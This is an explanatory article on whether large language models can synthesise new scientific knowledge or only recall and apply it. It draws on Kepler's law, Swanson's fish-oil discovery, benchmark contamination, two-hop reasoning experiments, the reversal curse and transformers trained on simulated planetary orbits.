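# Can large language models synthesise scientific knowledge, or only recall and apply it?

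## What separates recalling, applying and synthesising knowledge?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text, trained on a large share of what people have written. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. LLMs can state most of what a university textbook contains and solve many problems that appear in no textbook. Researchers disagree about whether they can also combine known things into new knowledge, or form a concept that appears in no text. They disagree partly because people use "memorising" and "reasoning" to mean different things, and because the same correct answer can look like either.

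### How a large language model is made

A large language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, developers feed it real text and adjust its weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. Formally, they reduce the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The weights are billions of numbers that set how strongly one node of the network acts on another, and nobody writes rules into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns its own internal representations of patterns, and that deeper layers combine simple features into more abstract ones.

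Training a network to predict text does not distinguish remembering from working things out. To predict the number in "a year on Mars lasts 1.88 Earth years", the network can lower its error either by memorising a sentence that appeared many times in its training data or by computing the number from Mars's distance from the Sun.

Pre-training is the first, broad round of training. Most companies keep its contents secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources, academic papers and other material, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on smaller datasets for a particular purpose. The model imitates good answers, then learns from pairs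 in which one answer is better than the other. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's later training, including reinforcement learning, at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the earlier total.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because it gives the model no text to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, but does not check the steps in between. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A version that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions first rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME,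 an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Because the steps do not have to match any existing solution, training can reinforce a route to the answer that no person ever wrote down, so "it repeats what people wrote" describes pre-training better than it describes the finished model.

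### Kepler's law, used three ways

*Recall* means reproducing a statement or solution that was in the training data, possibly reworded. (When the copy is nearly word for word, researchers speak of regurgitation.) Take Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which relates the length of a planet's year, T, to its distance from the Sun, r:

T² = k r³

Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its average distance r from the Sun by T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. A model that writes down this equation or states it in words has recalled the law.

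*Application* means using a known rule or method on a case that was not in the training data. For example, Kepler's third law, T² = kr³, can be used to calculate the length of Mars's year. If T is in Earth years and r is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, then k equals 1, because the Earth has T = 1 and r = 1. Mars orbits at 1.524 times the Earth's distance, so its year is √(1.524³) = √3.54, or about 1.88 Earth years.

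*Synthesis* means combining separately known things into a true and useful conclusion that no source states. For this, Kepler's law needs a partner from another part of physics. A body moving steadily round a circle of radius r covers 2πr in time T, and the geometry of circles gives its acceleration towards the centre:

a = 4π² r / T²

The formula holds for a stone on a string and contains nothing about planets, just as Kepler's law contains nothing about acceleration. Treat the orbits as circles, which for most planets is nearly right, and put k r³ in place of T²:

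a = 4π² r / (k r³) = 4π² / (k r²)

A planet twice as far from the Sun accelerates towards it a quarter as much. This is the inverse-square law, which isn't in either premise.

Edmond Halley had made essentially this step by early 1684, three years before Isaac Newton published the *Principia*, but it did not give him the theory of gravity. The result describes how planets accelerate around the Sun, but not what causes the acceleration or whether the same cause acts on a falling apple. In Newton's theory, one force acts between all bodies, so the Moon's acceleration can be compared with an apple's. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so its acceleration should be 1/3600 of the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. The circular-motion formula also gives 0.0027 when applied to the Moon's distance and orbital period. Checking this is application,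 but seeing the apple and the Moon as two instances of one thing is an abstraction that the substitution above does not supply.

*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, similarly distinguishes chaining well-known facts into a new fact, which it calls not terribly difficult, from producing a new conceptual idea on which other people can build. A harder test for the chained fact, it says, is whether anyone finds it interesting or important. The definition of synthesis includes the word "useful" for this reason. People will argue over individual cases because, as the commentary concedes, researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion.

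### A synthesis made from published papers alone

The best-known human case of synthesis from text is information scientist Don Swanson's 1986 work on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Swanson noticed that one group of papers connected the condition with thick, slow-flowing blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. No publication linked fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson proposed the link without doing an experiment, and coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge scattered across publications in this way.

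*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the method. A researcher starts with two subjects, A and C, that no paper connects, then searches the titles of the papers on each and lists the terms, B, that both sets share. If A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. The same procedure led Swanson from migraine to magnesium. Most of the work is discarding irrelevant terms, since any two medical literatures share many of them. The program that Swanson built with Neil Smalheiser came with a list of several thousand words to ignore, and an expert still had to read what was left.

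Swanson's synthesis produced a hypothesis that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), he cited a clinical trial at Albany Medical College as support. The trial's report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), covers 32 patients who took fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes over six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit. This small trial therefore supported the hypothesis for some patients but not others, a distinction missing from Swanson's chain of papers.

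Whether an answer is recall, application or synthesis depends on what its producer had already read. Researchers who later built programs to rediscover Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's had to deal with this problem, which also matters for LLMs. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* restricts its search to papers from before 1986, because the hypothesis counts as public knowledge from that year on. A program with a 1990 library might find Swanson's own article, and repeating its claim that fish oil may help Raynaud patients would be recall, whereas reaching the same claim from the papers of 1985 would be synthesis.

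### Why an answer does not show which ability produced it

It is very hard to establish what an LLM has already read. Any current model can derive the inverse-square law from Kepler's law, but this is weak evidence of synthesis because the derivation is in many textbooks. The length of the Martian year is in many textbooks too, so a model that gives it correctly may be recalling it rather than applying Kepler's law.

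*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of a logical fallacy, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. The question looks like a test of logic, but it tests recall, because even a clever person could not work out the Latin name without having met it before. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a system may place Paris in Europe because its training stored Paris, France and Europe close together, without grasping that anything in a country inside Europe is also in Europe. It cites work on abstract grid puzzles in which models that produced the right final grid frequently failed the intermediate steps. It also concludes that LLMs answer syllogisms by predicting probable words rather than executing a rule, but this goes further than its evidence, because a correct output does not show whether the model applied a rule.

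Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close hints to them, in a model's training data. In the crudest cases, the training data contain the questions word for word. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Contamination can also distort research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which spurious rewards improved a model as much as true ones did, which can happen when earlier training data already contain the test.

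Paraphrase is the larger difficulty, because software that looks for matching strings will catch a copied question but not a reworded one. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched Olmo 3's training data for what they call semantic duplicates, items so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One test exercise, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function with different variable names. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set of competition programming. These figures are lower bounds, since the search covered only a 1% sample of the pre-training text. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

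To measure how much the duplicates matter, the same team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, whose duplicates the model had not seen, so it had not just memorised answers. But its score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The team calls such gains shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at this kind of test and at little else. The puzzles are a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on them to begin with. When duplicates made up just 4 items in 10,000, roughly the rate the team estimates for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

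Training corpora are also so large that no expert can say with confidence that an idea is absent from them. A person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need more than 30,000 years to read 5.9 trillion tokens. Outsiders cannot search the corpora of commercial models at all, so they can only test the models indirectly. One method hides an answer option from a published test question and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models restore the missing option far more often than chance would predict on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The most likely explanation is that the models had seen the questions.

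### Tests that try to tell the abilities apart

Researchers have four main ways round the problem, each with a gap of its own.

Researchers can control the training data. An experimenter who trains a small model only on simulated planetary orbits knows exactly what its training data contained. With larger open models, researchers can trace answers back to training documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how much individual pre-training documents influenced a model's answers. Factual answers depended more on particular documents. Documents that helped with one reasoning problem tended to help with others that needed the same procedure on different numbers. This is decent evidence that recall and application differ inside the model as well as in definition. However, the models used in controlled training experiments are mostly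 far smaller than the ones people argue about.

Researchers can test whether a model is applying a rule or recalling an answer by changing the rule. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, it is 63. A model that has only stored sums will give 62. Kepler's law can be changed in the same way. If the law were T² = k r⁴, Mars would take 2.32 years to go round the Sun, and a model that answers 1.88 has recalled the real figure. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, reviews work of this kind and reports that all the models in the base-9 study did worse under the changed rule, though GPT-4 declined less than the others. The paper's own test asked for a substitute tool. For carrying water without a glass, the options included a swimming cap, which would work, and a plate and a fork, which are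 only associated with glasses. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 38.7% of the time. GPT-4o, when told to assess each option first, reached 85.0%, against 85.8% for people. Both models are now old, and the improvement between them is a reason not to treat a failure on altered rules as permanent. Success is also hard to interpret, because base 9 is in textbooks too and a model may have learned it there.

Researchers can limit the corpus by date, as those who retested Swanson's findings did. Bekhuis proposed in 2006 that developers of discovery programs take other well-established findings, search only the literature up to a cutoff date, and check whether the program produces the finding. The equivalent for an LLM is to train it only on text written before a chosen year. This approach is vulnerable to leakage, because a single later footnote or modern preface can reveal the answer.

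Researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved. This is the best safeguard against recall, because no text should contain the answer, though a problem labelled "open" may have been solved in a forgotten paper. Even when a problem is truly open, a correct solution doesn't show whether the model applied knowledge or synthesised it, because the missing step may have been one long calculation by a familiar method.

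None of these designs separates the abilities sharply, because the differences between them are gradual. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about LLMs, describes memorisation as more than word-for-word storage. Models can assemble a passage from several overlapping near-copies, which is already a little like combining sources. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalising well. Application can also resemble synthesis, since computing Mars's year combines a known law with a known distance. It counts as application because the law itself specifies where the distance goes, whereas nothing in Kepler's law points to the formula for a stone on a string. Reasonable people will disagree about how far apart two pieces of knowledge must be before combining them counts as synthesis. *Disentangling generalization and memorization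 in large language models using chess* (2026) compares performance across tasks that require differing degrees of memorisation and reasoning, from well-known positions to ones where little stored knowledge applies, rather than sorting answers into memorised and reasoned.

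## Can a model join facts it learned separately?

The smallest possible synthesis combines two facts. Suppose one document says that Russ is married to Hay, and another says that Hay was born in the town of Showing. A reader needs both documents to answer the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes one step from Russ to Hay and another from Hay to Showing. Hay, who links the two facts, is called the bridge.

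A language model can join two facts in the prompt, in written reasoning, or inside its weights. When both facts are in the prompt, the model only has to match one with the other. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT), the model recalls the first fact, writes "Russ is married to Hay", and can then continue from that sentence as it would from any other text. If the facts are only in its weights and it must answer at once, the model has to do both look-ups within its layers before it produces the first word of the answer, which researchers call latent reasoning.

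Older models could join facts in the prompt, but not reliably. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that LLMs tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises. Newer models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a look-up table for every step. When the prompt repeated the material, the model chained two or three steps without error, and four steps more than 75% of the time. But this task is string matching and needs no knowledge, and facts that a model has only in its weights are much harder to join.

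### A hundred thousand invented people

To rule out contamination, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small language models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and studied Communications. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on questions about 50,000 others. The models' training had included the biographies of these 50,000 but no questions about them.

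Plain retrieval worked well when the training text varied in wording. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, the models answered more than 96% of simple questions correctly, compared with 9.7% when each person had only one biography. Even with varied wording, a model that gave someone's full date of birth could fail when asked for the year alone, which always came after the month and day in the training text.

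Allen-Zhu and Li then asked questions that depend on a stored fact without being that fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. They also gave each of 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked whose subject was luckier. Some models learned only to answer at once. Others also saw examples in which the stored fact came before the answer ("October. Yes."). These are the results after training on questions about 50,000 people:

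| Question about people in the test half | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the subject's score, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

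In the last row, writing "Communications; Music" before the answer takes a model from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. The model needs the luckiness scores either way and learns them from the same number of examples. It fails when answering immediately because it cannot use facts it can recite until it has written them out.

The even-month result counts against the strongest version of the claim, that language models cannot perform even one such step without writing it down. Accuracy rose from 60.4% after training on 2,500 people to 95.3% after 50,000, so models can learn the step, but they needed far more than the dozen or so examples that sorting twelve months into two groups ought to take. With the 100 subjects, even 2.5 million examples left a model barely above guessing. Models trained on examples with and without written steps were hardly better at answering immediately than models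 that had never seen a written step.

The models failed almost completely when the look-up ran backwards, from facts about a person to their name. Allen-Zhu and Li asked who was born on a given date in a given city, studied a given subject at a given university, and worked for a given company. The models gave the right first name close to 0% of the time, whatever their size or training method. Accuracy rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name.

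GPT-4 showed the same pattern. It gave correct birth dates for 99% of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, but when asked whether the birth month was even-numbered, it was right only 50.7% of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) reported in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models* that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on questions like these in October 2024.

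### Why the order of a fact matters

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same backwards failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, each in 30 paraphrases. When the description came before the name in training ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model correctly named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in training, accuracy on the same task was 0%, and the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set.

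This happens because training rewards the model for predicting each word from the words before it. If the text reads "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", training raises the probability of the title given the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first, so training doesn't strengthen the link in that direction. GPT-4 easily reverses the statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure doesn't come from an inability to do the logic.

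Famous facts usually appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, which hides the difficulty models have in reversing what they learn. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a correct parent 79% of the time. Given those parents, it named the child 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that more data will not solve this, because most facts are rare in a corpus of any size. They trained models on text in both directions, which mostly helped.

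Other ways of training weaken the effect too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which predicts strictly from left to right, scored 0%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes a similar case for models that restore hidden words. The reversal curse is therefore a limit of left-to-right training, not of neural networks in general. The 2026 paper also cautions that swapping two terms is not always a valid inference (every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog).

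This matters for synthesis because making a useful connection often requires recalling facts in the opposite order from how people wrote them. For example, someone looking for Swanson's link between Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil might start from the disease, get to thick blood, and then need a substance that thins it. If every paper on fish oil began with the oil and ended with its effect on blood, a model relying on its weights alone would have to get from the effect back to the oil.

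### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models store more than sentences, contrary to what the experiments so far could suggest. The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these places and known cities, using about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no close neighbour could reveal the hidden city's identity. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures in the model's earlier training.

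No single training example identifies City 50337, because one distance only places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. Yet when asked what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They could also use this conclusion to answer other questions. When asked to choose a common food in the hidden city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%.

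In another variant, the hidden fact was the bias of a coin, and each training example was a single flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two answers.

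A third variant used 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The models saw only inputs and outputs, for example that a function turns 19 into 6, but could then write Python definitions for most of the functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down". They could also define x + 883, which is unlikely to be a standard textbook example. They could work back from an output to the input, although the training examples always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse does not apply here because the models already knew how to invert simple functions.

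The models struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When asked to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though the training set included examples of this for other functions. In the hardest variant, each example came from one of two unnamed functions, and the models were poor at identifying the two functions, though better than chance.

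Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on thousands, and it essentially failed for the cities and coins. Usually, putting information in the prompt works better than fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning may have done better here because gradual changes to the weights suit averaging many weak clues, whereas a model that must answer at once has no chance to work through the calculation. The prompt test used GPT-3.5 without written reasoning, so it is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

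*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea from finding a pattern to explaining it. Abduction means inferring a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling observation. The models in the study used facts from earlier training to explain examples they encountered later.

### Two facts that never shared a page

City 50337 became useful because the fine-tuned model could connect it to Paris, about which it had already learned a great deal. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models without that earlier learning by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 chains like the one linking Russ, Hay and Showing, with each fact in a separate document. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They tested the models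 on the other 243.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they answered immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers thought the facts might be stored in the wrong order, since a network runs through its layers once and cannot return to a lower layer to retrieve the second fact. They trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this made no difference.

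Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts appeared in the same document, or when only the first fact was invented. For example, a model learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew who created Scala. In tests of this kind, the model immediately answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. This figure understates how well it combined facts it knew, because it knew only about 65% of the second facts to begin with.

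Balesni and colleagues guessed that one familiar fact helps because a model learns a new answer such as "Hay" as a word to output, in a form it can't use to look up something else about Hay. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a closely related idea on edited facts. For example, a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. On 213 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 30% right after ordinary fine-tuning, although it could nearly always state the new fact. Shi then recorded the original model's internal state as it read the word "Japan", and copied that state into the middle layers at the point where the question refers to the person's country. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28% to about 54%.

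Shi also built a training method that stores new facts in this form from the start. A model trained this way reached 71%, compared with 54% for the original model on the same chains with its own pre-trained facts. So the model could already perform the second step, but ordinary fine-tuning had not stored the new facts in a form that step could use. The method only works when the model already knows the bridge, as it does with Japan but not with Hay.

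Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch and found a second obstacle. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts in two-hop combinations. The trained model could join a new pair of facts if the second fact had been the second step of a combination in training. Otherwise, it stayed near chance. For facts that had never been a second step, the upper layers had learned only to pass a finished answer to the output, not to look the fact up. Running the text through the same layers twice removed the problem.

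Models get better at joining facts as they scale up, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's study, tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. All scored at least 99% when asked directly for a person's year of birth. When the question required finding another person first, most scored close to chance, and the best got about half right.

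Nobody outside the company knows which facts appeared together in a commercial model's training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore discard questions whose first and last terms may have shared a training document. Greenblatt instead builds chains of facts so odd that nobody is likely to have written them down. One question adds the atomic number of iodine to 1900 to get a year, then asks on what day of the month that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was born. Iodine's atomic number is 53, the 1953 winner was Frits Zernike, and he was born on the 16th.

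Gemini 3 Pro answered that question correctly without writing any steps. It got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the network more tokens to compute over. Without them it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt also had to use a workaround to switch off Gemini's reasoning, and says there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still took place. Even so, a model from late 2025 was joining pre-trained facts in its weights far more often than guessing can explain. Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion that scale would not easily overcome such limits looks too pessimistic for this kind of question.

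### What writing the steps down changes

Reasoning models normally write out their steps, and this removes much of the difficulty. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about made-up categories, structured like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory in writing before answering. On questions that required joining two facts, it did nearly as well as the same model with all the documents in its prompt. The training also helped with a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not used, whereas adding ready-made inferences to the training data helped only with the facts they covered.

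Strict reversals remained hard. When asked which invented person was a record-breaking free-diver, the trained model recalled names one at a time, along with what each person was known for, until one fitted. This is a sensible way round the reversal curse because it replaces one look-up from description to name with many from name to description. It fails when the model never produces the right name or recalls a description incorrectly. Accuracy was well above that of a model that answered immediately, which failed even with 16 attempts, but well below the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt.

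Written reasoning also helps models recall single facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models can recall 10–20% of facts only by reasoning first, with the largest gains where direct recall is weakest. Some of the improvement on two-hop questions may therefore come from better recall of each fact rather than better joining. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that reasoning models do not, by default, reason about stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better. However, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

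The reversal curse still holds for facts that appeared in only one order in a left-to-right model's training data, and reasoning only partly overcomes it. Models that learn two newly invented facts through ordinary fine-tuning also still fail to join them without written steps. The strongest models can now use stored facts without writing them down, but their accuracy falls quickly with each extra step.

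### Why joining facts is not yet discovery

Language models can join facts they learned separately, which is the basic operation of synthesis. A model that could only return statements from its training data could not have inferred "Paris" from a list of distances. But a question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" names the person to start from and both relations to follow, so it tells the model which facts to join. Swanson had no such question to guide him. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all worthless, so much of the work in a real synthesis is finding a pair worth joining.

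The experimenters also knew the answer to each question. They could therefore be sure that an answer existed, that the training data were sufficient to reach it, and that they would recognise it if the model gave it. Chaudhry and colleagues also used the answers to train the model, rewarding it when it was right. A scientist with a new hypothesis has no known answer to check against and has to find another way to tell a real connection from a plausible one.

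The model had learned about Paris before the experiment, so it only had to identify which familiar place fitted the distances, not form the idea of a city. Newton's problem was different, because no text described a single force acting on both apples and moons. Chaudhry and colleagues ran into a small version of this difficulty. A model can only check a name that it first generates, so they added training examples in which the model had to give a random name from the set, so that every candidate had some chance of coming up. A model might still propose a new scientific idea, since one can be put together from old words, but nobody can put that idea on the list of candidates in advance.

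## Does a model trained on planetary orbits discover gravity?

Identifying City 50337 as Paris did not require a new idea. A harder test is to train a network from scratch on planetary positions alone, then look for signs that it has discovered gravity.

The history of astronomy gives two levels of success to compare it with. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Later in the century, Newton explained the ellipses by a force:

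F = G m M / r²

Here m is the planet's mass, M is the Sun's, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses describe the shape of an orbit, and Newton's law gives the mechanism that produces it. A network that had learned the mechanism would have a world model, which is an internal representation of the state (here the masses, positions and velocities) and of the rules that turn one state into the next.

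### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The planets orbited at between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and their orbits were shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. For each system, the researchers recorded the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of either a week or six months and joined them into one sequence. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens.

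The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind almost all LLMs. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Language models predict tokens rather than measurements, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide, and made every bin a token. They then trained the model as they would on text, with positions in place of words.

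The network predicted orbits extremely well, including those in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R² was above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At 100 steps ahead, the network's squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

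Accuracy like this doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. It could be computing forces, fitting ellipses or using many rules of thumb that work for the orbits it was trained on.

### What a learner assumes when the data run out

Vafa and colleagues devised a test, called an inductive bias probe, to tell these possibilities apart. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when it has seen only a few examples. Every learner needs one because, roughly, no learner beats another on average if any rule at all might have produced the data (the "no free lunch" theorem). A physicist who measured some new quantity at a few points in a solar system would assume that it depended on the masses, positions and velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in the same way.

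To run the probe, the researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state and fine-tune the network on a few examples of it. They record the network's predictions for other inputs, then repeat the process on the original network with a new quantity. They check whether the predictions depend on the state, not whether they are correct, because a few examples can usually be continued in several reasonable ways.

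The idea is easiest to see with a counter on a row of three squares. The counter starts on square 1, R moves it right and L moves it left. The sequences R and RRL both end on square 2, while RR and RLRR both end on square 3. In each round, the experimenter labels each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled sequences, and collects its predictions for these four. Suppose that four rounds give the following (invented) results:

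| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | R (square 2) | RRL (square 2) | RR (square 3) | RLRR (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first measure, *respecting state* (R-IB), is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. Two such pairs over four rounds make eight comparisons. The predictions agree in six, so R-IB is 0.75.

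The second measure, *distinguishing state* (D-IB), is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction. Four pairs over four rounds make 16 comparisons, and the predictions agree in eight, so D-IB is 0.5. Even a perfect learner would score 0.5 here, because random labelling gives both squares the same number half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

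When the researchers ran this test with a row of five squares, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only about 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. So a poor result for a transformer doesn't show that learning by prediction must fail.

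Part of the explanation is that squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next moves. The transformer was more likely to treat these squares alike than squares with different legal moves. The researchers found the same tendency with boards in the game Othello.

Masses and positions vary continuously, so the test needs a different score for orbits. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each for a different invented quantity, a weighted sum of the parts of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. They then measured how far apart the copies' predictions were for pairs of orbits. For comparison they used an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. If the network extrapolated from the state, pairs that were close together for the oracle would be close together for the network too. Instead, the network often made different predictions for orbits in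 nearly the same state, and it also made similar predictions for some orbits whose states were very different.

### Fine-tuning the network to predict force

The force test is more direct. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force for 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the strongest on each planet had a magnitude of 1.

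Predicting the force should be fairly easy because the Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3%. The correct force vector always points at the Sun and has a length between about 0.93 and 1. The network still predicted the forces poorly, whereas an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states, using the same 1% of the forces, did well.

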